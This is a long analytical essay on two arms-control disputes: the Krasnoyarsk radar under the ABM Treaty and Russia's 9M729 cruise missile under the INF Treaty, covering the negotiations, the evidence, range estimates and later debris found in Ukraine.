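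The Americans did not dispute the explanation. Shultz told Shevardnadze that the Soviet hosts had openly shown the inspectors their plans, and that Washington had no trouble verifying what the Soviet side had said. He still called it a violation, because the two sides had agreed in 1978 that a radar of a type tested for missile defence could be placed only at permitted defence sites and test ranges, whatever its function. Powell explained that the question "was not the purpose of the radar, but its location". Shultz said the rule was so strict because the negotiators had worried that many lesser radars could add up to a significant capability.

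Shevardnadze asked Shultz why the Soviet government would have invited inspectors to the scene of a violation, and whether he thought the Soviets were naive. This argument was irrelevant because the rule was about the radar's location. It would have been quite a good argument if the rule had been about purpose, since openness is some evidence of an innocent purpose.

The rule did not end every argument. Karpov said there was no radar at Gomel, only a rotating tower with a mirror antenna. Shevardnadze insisted that the Pawn Shop was a van, while Shultz said the van was a radar. But the possible remedies were clear. Powell suggested that the Soviet side destroy the parts or take them back to a test range, and Shevardnadze thought the matter could come off the agenda quickly. Karpov had already told the Americans in August that Moscow would dismantle Gomel if the two sides settled the Krasnoyarsk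 dispute.

### Telling radars apart

At the 1988 review, the Soviet delegation proposed measures to make future disputes like the one over Krasnoyarsk easier to settle. Each side would tell the other in advance about any large phased-array radar it planned and its purpose, and the two would agree on features that distinguished missile-defence radars from others. The US government had already instructed its delegates to reply that features visible from a satellite could not distinguish missile-defence radars from early-warning radars. According to those instructions, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a radar's role also depended on the other systems it could work with, so an outsider had to judge the whole network.

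Modifying the radar would have been a doubtful remedy, because nobody could certify that a modified radar was harmless if nobody could tell from its features whether it could serve in a missile defence.

Washington drew a different conclusion from the difficulty of judging purpose when the dispute was about sensors in space. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles, would need such sensors, and the Soviet side wanted to limit them. Shultz replied that the functions of different sensors were impossible to distinguish and that trying to do so would cause serious disputes, so the parties should leave them unrestricted. At Krasnoyarsk, Washington treated the same kind of difficulty as a reason to remove the radar entirely. Both positions can be defended, though each also suited the United States.

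### The Soviet offers

The Soviet Union offered early on to mothball Krasnoyarsk if the United States mothballed Thule and Fylingdales, with both sides dropping their claims. The Reagan administration refused to trade radars it considered lawful for an unlawful one.

On 21 November 1987 six senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, considered what else to try. Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, suggested stopping all work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same in Britain and agreed to talks about its radars. "As a measure of last resort", Moscow could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The six did not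 try to persuade one another that the radar was for tracking satellites. They dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased and untrue, which, if they chose those words deliberately, suggests they accepted the accusation about Krasnoyarsk.

Moscow would have gained a lot by giving up an unfinished radar if the United States had guaranteed the ABM Treaty for ten years in return. Moscow wanted to hold back SDI, and the United States could not deploy a nationwide defence without leaving the treaty, which forbade one. Washington refused because, as Ifft told his Soviet lunch companion in September 1988, the United States could not appear to give something in exchange for the correction of a violation. The offer also covered only the equipment, and Reagan had told his delegation to reject any plan that merely emptied the buildings.

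Moscow reduced its demands at the treaty review in Geneva in August 1988. On the first day, Karpov had lunch alone with General William Burns, the head of the American arms control agency. Burns's account of the lunch went to Powell in an electronic message, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. Karpov said his side recognised that the radar was in the wrong location. He said electronic or physical baffles could restrict the angle of its beam so that it could only track objects in space, and American inspectors could confirm this. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said that Moscow might have to destroy the radar. In return, he wanted a phrase in the closing statement expressing mutual satisfaction with the treaty.

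Six days later Karpov said that he had no instructions to offer to destroy the radar, and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed doing so. He suggested instead that Soviet and American crews jointly run it to track objects in deep space. Washington told Burns to "just say no!" The conference ended on 31 August without a joint statement. The next day, eight days after Karpov had conceded the main point over lunch, the Soviet delegation publicly repeated its longstanding claim that the station was for tracking space objects and that the treaty did not restrict it.

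Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made the next offer in a speech at Krasnoyarsk that September. He proposed turning the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze argued for this with some emotion when he met Shultz. He said Soviet, American, Indian, Japanese and other scientists would go through the site, remove whatever broke the treaty and use the rest, and he asked why the radar should be destroyed if science could use it. Shultz did not object to a research centre, but he wanted to know whether Gorbachev meant to demolish the radar and build a centre in its place, or to finish the radar and let scientists use it. He said the site could not end up with a large phased-array radar "in whole or in part". Shevardnadze replied that they agreed on this.

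Their agreement did not last long. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the day of the next session, Burns reported there that the Soviet side wanted to destroy only the face of the transmitter antenna and keep the building. Krasnoyarsk had separate buildings for sending out radio waves and receiving the echoes. Karpov argued that the radar was useless without the transmitter.

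Karpov argued again for keeping the receiver over breakfast with Burns in New York on 27 September. Burns recorded the conversation in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988). He asked why the Soviets would keep the receiver if the radar was useless without its transmitter. Karpov said that Soviet experts thought it could work with another kind of transmitter for limited space research, though he did not know the technical details. He was more convincing about money, saying that the Soviet Union had put "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" into the site, that many people in Moscow opposed any dismantling, and that the leadership wanted to recover what it could. The receiver building was also much taller than the transmitter building.

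### Why Washington wanted the buildings down

In late September 1988 Nitze and Timbie, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, gave Shultz two tests for any settlement. It had to end the site's ability to give early warning, and it had to ensure that building an early-warning or missile-defence radar there would again take the Soviet Union as long as the negotiators had expected in 1972. They thought the Soviet side would have to destroy the two antennas and the two buildings that held them up to pass both tests, but the power supply and support buildings could stay. Reagan's instructions for the review had gone further and required the foundations to be destroyed with explosives.

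The old concern about time was that large radars took far longer to build than interceptors. Carlucci wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant* that the Pentagon believed Soviet crews could set up the first sites of a new interceptor system within about two months of breaking ground. If the radars were already built, a rival might have only a couple of months' warning of a nationwide defence, rather than years.

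American estimates show roughly how much of that warning time had already passed at Krasnoyarsk. Photographic analysts thought construction had begun in about the first half of 1981. In September 1987, the congressmen thought the radar needed at least two more years. On those figures, the whole job would take a little over eight years, and more than six had already passed. A freeze would have left Moscow about two years from a working radar for as long as the building stood, and free to resume construction at any time. This is why the U.S. delegation insisted in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that even a full halt to construction was not enough.

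The conversion offers had the same weakness. Technicians can take baffles off again, scientists can hand a building back to the army, and a new antenna face can go up on an old wall much faster than anyone could build the wall. Burns gave Karpov a rule of thumb: after the dismantling, getting the radar back should take at least as long as building one at Krasnoyarsk from scratch. (Limits that a developer builds into an AI model may be hard put to meet such a standard.)

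Karpov's most ambitious technical proposal was to replace the transmitter's phased array with a parabolic dish. He called this a radical solution that would remove any worry about early warning. But Nitze and Timbie had noticed that Article VI(b) does not mention phased arrays. It restricts where early-warning radars can be built, and some dish radars can also give early warning.

It was still fair to object that the American case for demolition relied partly on the doubtful possibility that the radar was meant for battle management. Removing both antennas would have ended any early warning from the site. Only the argument about time required the buildings to come down as well, and Shultz defended it by saying that the treaty's main safeguard was its ban on inland battle-management radars. The CIA doubted that Krasnoyarsk would be any good for battle management, though the United States could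 show a violation without knowing which kind of missile radar this was. Podvig and Woolf allow that the American terms may have been too harsh, but they think American firmness probably helped to protect the ABM Treaty.

### The Soviet concession

In December 1988 Gorbachev told Reagan over lunch in New York that he thought he had ended the problem by transferring the radar from the military to the scientists. Shultz said he had noticed the word "dismantle" in the translation of Gorbachev's speech, and Gorbachev confirmed the translation, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the lunch. Reagan's aides told George Bush, the president-elect, that there seemed to be nothing new in Gorbachev's position and that giving the radar to scientists would not be enough, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the presidential transition.

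Gorbachev gave way the following September, promising Bush in a letter that the Soviet Union would take the station down without conditions. Shevardnadze delivered the letter and then met James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 22 and 23 September 1989. They sent their joint statement to the United Nations for circulation (Baker and Shevardnadze, 1989, *Letter dated 25 September 1989 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs*). The statement also mentioned Fylingdales, so Moscow still had its own complaint in mind. When a member of the House of Lords asked what this meant for Britain, the government replied that it was "a matter for the parties to the treaty", according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament.

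On 23 October, Shevardnadze publicly admitted to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids had been "an open violation" of the treaty. He said the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters" with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The leadership cannot have needed that long to find out the facts, since Katayev had written in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the paper of November 1987 on how to trade it away.

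In *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, Shevardnadze (1989) admitted the radar violation and also condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, which he said earlier leaders had decided on behind the backs of the party and the people. It is much easier to admit a predecessor's violation than one's own, and Karpov had readily told Burns that the decision to build the radar dated from the time of Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982.

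### Why Moscow gave way

Podvig and Woolf write that the evidence was strong enough to convince the Soviet Union to admit the violation, and that progress towards START, the treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, gave it a strong incentive to do so. The timing suggests that the incentive mattered more. The American case in 1989 was essentially the same as in 1985, based on the same site, bearing and antenna tilt, and Soviet officials had known for years that it was right. Yet in that time, what they asked for in exchange for giving up the radar fell from the closure of two American stations, to ten years of a guaranteed ABM Treaty, to favourable wording in a joint statement, and then to nothing.

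The radar had become a greater liability for the Soviet Union. In May 1988 Reagan directed his officials to make clear that the United States would sign no strategic arms agreement until the issue was resolved, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow summit. By the time he left office, people close to the talks described the agreement, START, as 80 to 90 per cent complete. The unfinished radar was holding up nuclear disarmament, which Gorbachev had made a large part of his programme.

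Washington had no other way to put pressure on Moscow that was nearly as good. It could have declared a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the injured party suspend the treaty, but Reagan's advisers split over this in July 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were against it because the United States had no project ready that the treaty prevented, while the Soviet Union could put up a national defence relatively quickly if the treaty ended. Powell passed on another worry, that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

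The Pentagon then drew up eleven possible responses, ranging from deploying 50 more Minuteman missiles to skipping a session of the consultative commission. Carlucci reported that all of them had drawbacks and at most limited military use. He thought the refusal to conclude START was already "a most fitting political response". Two days before he left office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to declare a material breach.

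In his letter of September 1989, Gorbachev also dropped his demand that START wait for an agreement on missile defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. Evidence about the radar cannot explain this second concession, but a wish to clear the way for START would explain both. Shevardnadze presented them together and said they should make the treaty "quite a realistic prospect", as The Press' *Arms treaty progress* (1989) reported. However, he insisted that Moscow could still leave START if the United States broke the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*.

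Moscow probably also gave up the radar to protect the ABM Treaty. While the radar stood, supporters of SDI could argue that America needed defences because Moscow was cheating. The Christian Science Monitor editorial *And in Moscow* said that this argument had now vanished, "as Shevardnadze no doubt intended".

The evidence had more influence in Washington than in Moscow. This mattered because START would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1987 the Senate had voted overwhelmingly, and the House of Representatives unanimously, to support Reagan's finding that the radar was a violation. Members of Congress could follow the argument without secret intelligence, since a map showed that the radar was far from the border and faced the wrong way. In private, even Soviet delegates to the consultative commission had to concede that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space,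 which weakened the Soviet explanation. If the case had been less clear, more senators might have overlooked the radar, and Gorbachev could perhaps have kept it and still got his treaty.

Soviet crews began taking the radar down in May 1990, eight months after his letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The two governments signed START the following year.

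## How the United States argued that the 9M729 was a banned missile

The INF Treaty restricted how far a missile could fly, which depends mostly on how much fuel fits inside. Outsiders therefore could not check the case against the 9M729 on a map, the way members of Congress could check where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced.

### What counted as a banned cruise missile

The treaty's text, published by the Reagan Library, bans two classes of ground-launched missiles. "Shorter-range" missiles have a range capability of at least 500 and up to 1,000 kilometres, and "intermediate-range" missiles have one of more than 1,000 and up to 5,500. The ban does not cover missiles that can fly less than 500 kilometres.

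The treaty defined the range capability of a new ballistic missile as the longest distance to which its owner had tested it, but that of a new cruise missile as the longest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the earth's surface. Suppose a state builds a missile that can fly 1,500 kilometres but never tests it beyond 450. A ballistic missile of this kind would be legal because its range capability would be 450 kilometres, but a cruise missile would break the treaty because its range capability would be 1,500 kilometres.

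Russia may have benefited from the more lenient definition in the case of the 9M723, the ballistic missile of its Iskander system. Fabian Hoffmann argues in The Insider's *With neighbors like these* that the missile can almost certainly fly more than 500 kilometres on its most efficient path. It counted as legal because Russia originally tested it below that distance.

The definition for cruise missiles closed this loophole but was harder to apply. A test record shows how far a cruise missile flew, but not how much fuel it had left. Podvig and Woolf also call the definition "rather vague". A missile's range varies with its speed, its height and the weight of its warhead, and the treaty's articles do not say which values are standard. This hardly matters for a missile that can fly 2,000 kilometres, but it could matter for one that can fly 480, as Russia said of the 9M729, because a slightly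 more fuel-efficient flight might reach the treaty's 500-kilometre limit.

The treaty did not restrict cruise missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and a navy may well want to test such a missile on land first. Article VII therefore made an exception for a cruise missile that was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode". A country could launch it to any distance at a test site if the launcher was fixed, was used only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

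Satellite photographs can show whether a launcher is fixed to the ground. But the words "to be used" made this a permitted-use exception, like the one for space-tracking radars in the ABM Treaty. Whether a 2,000-kilometre flight from a test pad was lawful therefore depended on what the owner meant to do with the missile afterwards. Other states might learn that only years later, when the missile appeared on a truck.

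The treaty also applied the ban to whole types. If one ground-launched missile had a banned range, every missile of its type counted as banned, and once a launcher had held or fired a type of missile, all launchers of the same model counted as launchers for that type. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, mention a suggestion that the 9M729 could use the launcher of the Iskander-M, a lawful system. If it could, Russia would have had to destroy those launchers along with the missiles.

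### The American argument

When the Obama administration publicly accused Russia in July 2014, it neither named the missile nor explained how it broke the treaty. The Trump administration named the 9M729 in late 2017. The explanation came a year later, in November 2018, from the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, made three claims of fact:

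- Russia flew a cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher.
- Russia flew a cruise missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.
- Both were the same missile, the 9M729.

If all three claims are true, Russia broke the treaty. The long flights show that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres. The mobile launcher shows that Russia meant to use it on land, so the exception for naval and air-launched missiles does not apply. Russia therefore had a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, even though it had never flown it that far from a mobile launcher.

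The US case depended on the claim that both launchers had fired the same missile. If the missiles were different, both sets of flights could have been lawful. The missile on the fixed launcher could have been a naval missile, which Russia was free to test to any distance from such a launcher, and the one on the mobile launcher could have been a short-range weapon for the army.

The fullest public version of the argument is in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019). *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) reports that the department released it on 22 August 2019, twenty days after the treaty ended. The State Department report places both sets of flights at Kapustin Yar, a missile test range in south-western Russia. Russian engineers installed the fixed launcher on a pad in a part of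 the range where they had previously tested lawful missiles. By 2015 they had completed a test programme that used both launchers.

The department thought Russia had arranged the tests to hide what it was doing. At the same time, Russia was developing another cruise missile for the Iskander system, the 9M728, also called the R-500. Both missiles came from the Novator design bureau, and Russia tested both at Kapustin Yar. American officials treated the 9M728 as lawful and thought Moscow was relying on it to disguise the 9M729 tests. An observer who saw a 9M729 make a short flight from a mobile launcher might mistake it for a 9M728.

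The United States gave Russia some details, including the coordinates of the tests, the Russian name for the mobile launcher's chassis and the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). These details would help Russian officials identify the missile and the tests the Americans meant, but would not show that the missile on the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the mobile launcher.

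On that point Coats said only "the same missile", and the U.S. Department of State cited "U.S. intelligence assessments". Podvig and Woolf write that by all indications the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical, but that it never released this evidence to Russia or the public. It did share the evidence with some NATO allies, who supported the American conclusion. Their support deserves some weight, because the European allies had much to lose from the end of the treaty and would probably have welcomed a flaw in the American case.

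The Insider's analysis suggests that the evidence included satellite photographs and telemetry, the data a missile transmits to its engineers in flight. Telemetry could in principle settle the matter. If it showed that two missiles had the same engine behaviour and rate of fuel use, and both had started with the same amount of fuel, it would be hard to maintain that they were different weapons. But publishing intercepted signals would reveal to Russia which of its transmissions the United States could read. Coats complained that Russian officials kept asking for more information in order to learn how the Americans had found out. He was probably right about their motive, but a falsely accused government would have asked for the same information.

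The State Department also relied on circumstantial evidence. Sergey Ivanov, then Russia's defence minister, told his American counterpart in October 2004 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty, and in 2006 he publicly called it "a Cold War relic". In 2007 he proposed that both countries withdraw, and Washington declined. Development of the 9M729 had probably begun by then. Russia said unusually little about the missile compared with its other modern cruise missiles, and it did not explain the flights from the fixed launcher. This evidence makes a deliberate violation more believable, but it does not help much in identifying whether a particular missile on a test pad was a 9M729 or a naval missile, because Russia was developing both.

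### A naval missile on the wrong launcher

Before the United States explained its accusation, outside analysts had to guess what the violation was. In 2015 Pavel Podvig suggested that the missile was a naval one and that Russia had tested it from the wrong kind of launcher. The exception in Article VII covered only tests from a fixed launcher that was used solely for testing and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. If Russian engineers had used a mobile launcher, or one that looked like an army launcher, the naval missile would have counted as ground-launched, and Russia would have broken the treaty without building a secret land-based weapon.

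He thought the 9M729 was a fairly compelling candidate, but several details did not fit. American officials had repeatedly said that the missile was not the Iskander. Russia's long-range cruise missiles seemed to be about eight metres long, while a missile for the Iskander's launcher would have been about six. He had also heard, on what he considered good authority, that the missile had its own launcher, apparently a lawful one, and that a different launcher had prompted the accusation.

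The guess was sensible given the poor evidence, but the American account of 2018 contradicted it. According to Coats, Russia had used a fixed launcher for the long flights, as the exception required. The problem was that Russia later flew the missile from a mobile launcher. Podvig had accepted by the end of 2017 that the 9M729 was the missile in question.

Podvig also noted in 2015 that the difference between sea-launched and ground-launched cruise missiles is largely artificial. A naval missile can be put on a truck without much trouble. In February 2019 President Putin endorsed proposals to base the Kalibr on land. Russia had fired this naval cruise missile from ships at targets in Syria. According to Topychkanov and Davis, independent experts think the 9M729 could have been based on the Kalibr. The U.S. Department of State agreed that the 9M729 closely resembled both the Kalibr and the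 9M728, but called it "clearly a separate and distinguishable weapon".

This resemblance made the American claim harder for outsiders to judge. A Kalibr on the fixed launcher would have looked and flown much like a long-range 9M729. American analysts therefore had to rule out the possibility that the two sets of tests involved different missiles from the same designers, a long-range naval one and a short-range army one. Showing that the tested missiles were similar was not enough, because related missiles would be similar anyway. The analysts may have been able to rule this out, but they never explained how.

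### The Russian answer

Russian officials consistently said that Russia had never tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a banned range. Novator's general director mentioned successful tests of the 9M729 at a ceremony in March 2017, but according to Coats, the Russian government acknowledged that the missile existed only after Washington published its name. From then on, Moscow maintained that the missile was legal, which Coats called a "cover story".

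Moscow's account of the long flights is less clear. Coats complained in November 2018 that Russian officials still refused to answer questions about them. Podvig and Woolf write that Russia "apparently insisted" that the missile it had flown to long range from the fixed launcher was not the 9M729. This claim addressed the weak point of the American case. If it was true, the flights were probably lawful tests of a naval missile.

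In January 2019 General Mikhail Matveevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, told a briefing near Moscow that every test of a surface-to-surface missile at the site between 2008 and 2014, except those of intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty's limit. His slides gave the site's coordinates, which Podvig thought were probably the ones the Americans had supplied. If so, both governments were at least talking about the same launch pad.

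The meaning of Matveevsky's statement depends on whether "surface-to-surface" included naval missiles. If it did, he was denying that any cruise missile had flown far from that site, and either he or Coats had the facts wrong. If it didn't, his statement could still be true even if Russia had flown a Kalibr 2,000 kilometres from the pad. Podvig noticed that the table of tests on display left out naval missiles, though the Russian term Matveevsky used can cover them.

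Podvig concluded that it was now Washington's turn to answer. American officials could have said plainly that Matveevsky was wrong, without revealing how they knew, but he predicted that they would repeat their talking points instead. He and Woolf later took a view more favourable to Washington, judging that the American evidence seemed convincing. Both views are reasonable, since the United States may have had good evidence and still argued its case poorly in public.

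Russian officials, too, could have strengthened their case. If the long flights were Kalibr tests, they could have identified those tests and offered to show American experts the missile. They may have had ordinary military reasons not to, since navies don't like to reveal how their missiles perform. But Russia had the missile, the test records and the engineers, so it was in a much better position to prove that the missiles were different than an outsider was to prove that they were the same.

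### What the January 2019 display could show

Russia held the briefing on 23 January 2019 at an exhibition centre outside Moscow, for foreign journalists and military officials. The United States and most of its NATO allies refused to attend. The audience saw a launcher and a separate canister, the tube that holds the missile, but Topychkanov and Davis note it is unclear whether either contained a 9M729.

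The Hindu reported that Matveevsky gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. He gave the range of the older 9M728 as 490 kilometres. He said the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer because it had a more powerful warhead and a new guidance system. A cutaway drawing showed its engine and fuel tank as nearly identical to those of the 9M728. The figures are at least consistent, because a heavier missile with the same engine and fuel should fly slightly less far.

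Visitors to a display like this can compare the launcher with others and measure the canister, which sets an upper limit on the missile's length and width, but they cannot see how much of the missile is fuel tank. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts Of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* points out that Russia could easily make a missile that fits the same canister but carries more fuel and a smaller warhead. Visitors also could not be sure they were being shown the missile in dispute, because Russia could give the name 9M729 to any missile, including one that had never been tested from the fixed launcher at Kapustin Yar.

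Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, had rejected the idea of a display before it took place. Looking at a parked missile "doesn't tell me how far that missile can fly", she said, according to Space War's *US slams Russia over missile treaty*. She wanted to see the missile in tests where the Russian military could not "control the results".

One long test flight is enough to prove that a missile can fly far, but a short one does not prove that it cannot, because the owner can put in less fuel or program the missile to come down early. To confirm a range of 480 kilometres, inspectors would have needed to open a missile, measure the tank and find out how fast the engine burned fuel. They would also have needed to choose the missile themselves from a unit in the field, so that Russia could not prepare a special one. The treaty's inspectors had never had the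 job of checking what new missiles could do, and their right to inspect had lapsed long before.

### Working out the range from the missile's size

Hoffmann tried to avoid the argument about the tests. Under the treaty's definition, a cruise missile with enough fuel for a banned range was illegal whether or not anyone had flown it that far, so a good estimate of its fuel would be enough. In The Insider, he started with a length of 6.73 metres and a diameter of 51.3 centimetres, dimensions that Russia had stated or a Russian state news outlet had published. After allowing for the wings, structure and pipes, he estimated that the missile had room for about 433 litres of fuel.

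He assumed a dense missile fuel that weighs 0.94 kilograms a litre, which gives 407 kilograms. He took the engine to be the one in the Kalibr family, with a maximum thrust of about 449 kilograms-force, and assumed that it burns 0.7 kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram-force. At a cruising speed of 800 kilometres an hour the missile would need about 60 per cent of that thrust. The estimate is then

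fuel burned per hour = 0.6 × 449 × 0.7 ≈ 188 kilograms

range = (407 ÷ 188) × 800 ≈ 1,730 kilometres

This is three and a half times the legal limit, so the range would still exceed the limit even if the estimate contained some large errors. With ordinary kerosene, which is about 15 per cent less dense, the range would be nearly 1,500 kilometres. If the engine had to run at full thrust throughout to maintain the same speed, the range would be a little over 1,000 kilometres.

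The weak point in the Russian account is the size of the fuel tank. At Hoffmann's rate of fuel use, a flight of 480 kilometres takes 113 kilograms of fuel, or about 120 litres. A tank of that size would be little more than a quarter as large as the one he thinks would fit. He calls it "comically small" and does not believe the missile has one like it.

An oddly small fuel tank would certainly be wasteful in a missile that was free to fly any distance, but it could have resulted from turning the long-range Kalibr into a lawful army missile. Russian engineers might well have kept the body and engine, cut the fuel and used the space for a heavier warhead. Hoffmann's estimate shows that the 9M729 had room for enough fuel to fly a banned distance. That is strong evidence of what the missile could have become, but the treaty's definition depended on the fuel it could actually carry.

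The same method also casts doubt on whether the 9M728 was lawful, as Hoffmann acknowledges. If that missile is 53 centimetres shorter and all the missing length is fuel tank, it has about 110 litres less fuel and can still fly some 1,300 kilometres. Yet the United States treated it as lawful. Hoffmann suspects that it was a second violation, which nobody pursued because Russia had never flown the missile beyond 500 kilometres. Alternatively, Russia may have fitted small tanks to its army missiles, in which case the estimate for the 9M729 is much too high as well. American officials evidently had some reason other than the outside dimensions to treat the two missiles differently. The obvious candidate is the long flights from the fixed launcher, so Hoffmann's calculation does not entirely avoid the dispute about the tests.

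News reports often give a much longer range for the 9M729, 2,500 kilometres. That figure comes from *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a profile by the American research institute CSIS, which took it from a 2017 report by the US Air Force's intelligence centre. According to the profile, the centre later corrected its report and removed the ground-launched version, so the figure may be right but is not good evidence of the missile's range.

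### The missiles fired at Ukraine

New evidence about the missile's range came from the war in Ukraine, six years after the treaty ended. Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, said in October 2025 that Russia had been attacking his country with the 9M729. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a second Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since 21 August 2025 and twice in 2022. The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025) cautioned that the 2022 launches might not have been in combat, but Reuters later described them as missiles fired at Ukraine.

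One of the missiles hit a home in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine, on 5 October 2025. A military source said it had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, and the Ukrainian General Prosecutor's Office repeated the figure in a statement that November. Reuters examined images of the debris and found the marking 9M729 on two fragments. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, said the engine, its panelling and a tube full of cables were consistent with how he expected a 9M729 to look.

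*Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) reported that Ukrainian law enforcement sources had supplied ten images of more debris, from four regions of western Ukraine. Lewis thought that the images "really do appear to show the 9M729", and analysts at Janes, a British defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that they did. One source said that Russia had fired at least four more of the missiles on 17 February 2026 and had launched others since October.

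This evidence is open to some doubt. Ukraine is at war with Russia and was asking Washington for long-range missiles when it released the first figures. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs in the second set were taken, and nobody has published a radar track of the 1,200-kilometre flight. Markings are easy to fake, though a convincing engine would be harder.

The case does not depend on the exact distance, because Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. A missile launched from Russia that landed there must have flown further than the treaty's limit. Anyone can check that on a map, as they could with the Krasnoyarsk radar. If the fragments are genuine and came from where the Ukrainians say, the missile that Russia called the 9M729 in 2025 could fly much further than 480 kilometres.

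This does not prove that the missile could do so before August 2019, because Russia was free to enlarge the tank once the treaty had ended. At Hoffmann's rate of fuel use, a missile that could fly 480 kilometres would need about 180 more litres to reach 1,200. That much fuel would fill less than 90 centimetres of the missile's body, so Russian engineers could have made room by lengthening the missile or fitting a smaller warhead. GosNIIP, the Russian bureau that makes guidance systems for cruise missiles, had already referred to a "modernized version" in a report that Podvig discussed in 2015, so the name may have covered more than one design.

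A fragment in the February images has the serial number 0274, which hints at when the missile was built. CSIS cites an estimate that Russia had made fewer than 100 of the missiles by December 2018. If the numbers run in order from one, and 0274 is the number of the whole missile and not of a part, Russia probably built it after that date and possibly after the treaty's end. Fragments of a missile with a low number would be more useful, especially if they included enough of the tank to measure.

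Still, the evidence from Ukraine makes the American account more likely. The United States had said for years that the missile could fly well over 500 kilometres, and Russia had denied it. A missile with the same name then apparently flew more than 1,000 kilometres. Russia could have redesigned the missile in the meantime to extend its range, but the simpler explanation is that it had the range all along. Russia's defence ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about the launches, so it has not claimed that the missile was redesigned.

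The flights over Ukraine do not directly show which missile was on the fixed launcher in the earlier tests at Kapustin Yar, or whether Russia later put the same missile on a truck. Hoffmann has no doubt that Russia broke the treaty, but acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could verify the American account of those tests from public information.

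## Why the 9M729 dispute ended the treaty

The United States first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, and the INF Treaty ended a little over six years later. The White House (2019) counted more than 30 meetings about the missile in between. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the two governments had at least agreed on which building they were arguing about. They never agreed on the underlying facts about the 9M729, as Podvig and Woolf point out.

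### From the first complaint to withdrawal

American intelligence had watched the tests since 2008, but the United States did not complain until five years later. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state who led the talks with Russia, explained the delay to Congress in 2015, in testimony that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The treaty allowed Russia to test naval and air-launched missiles from land, and American analysts "simply did not know until later in the test series" that this missile was for use on land. This exception therefore delayed the dispute by several years.

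Some Republicans suspected that the Obama administration had held back news of Russian cheating to protect New START, a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, and the news might have led it to vote no. In *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, Christopher Ford (2025) reports that people he knows who worked on the intelligence told him this had not happened. Ford worked on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and then on President Trump's National Security Council. He is scathing about how the Obama administration handled the missile, so he had no obvious reason to cover for the administration.

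When the State Department published its finding in July 2014, Obama wrote to Putin proposing talks on how Russia could return to compliance. Officials met that September. The Russians denied the violation, complained that the Americans had brought no evidence, and accused the United States of violations of its own. Later meetings went much the same way.

The United States was slow to use the treaty's own forum, the Special Verification Commission. It preferred high-level direct talks, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*. The commission finally met on 15 and 16 November 2016, its first session in more than a decade, and Reif (2016), in *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, could not establish whether it had made any progress. Obama had two months left in office, and Russia reportedly began deploying the missile in December. Podvig and Woolf think the long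 delay in using the commission hindered the discussion. An earlier meeting might not have changed Russia's answer, but the missile would still have been in testing and easier to give up.

The Trump administration tried to penalize Russia for the violation. On 6 November 2017 Ford told Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, that the Pentagon would start research on its own intermediate-range missiles but would not conduct the flight tests that the treaty banned. On 29 November he publicly named the 9M729. The commission met again in December, and the US put two Russian missile design bureaus under export restrictions. In early 2018 the US announced a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines and said it might reconsider the weapon if, among other things, Russia returned to compliance.

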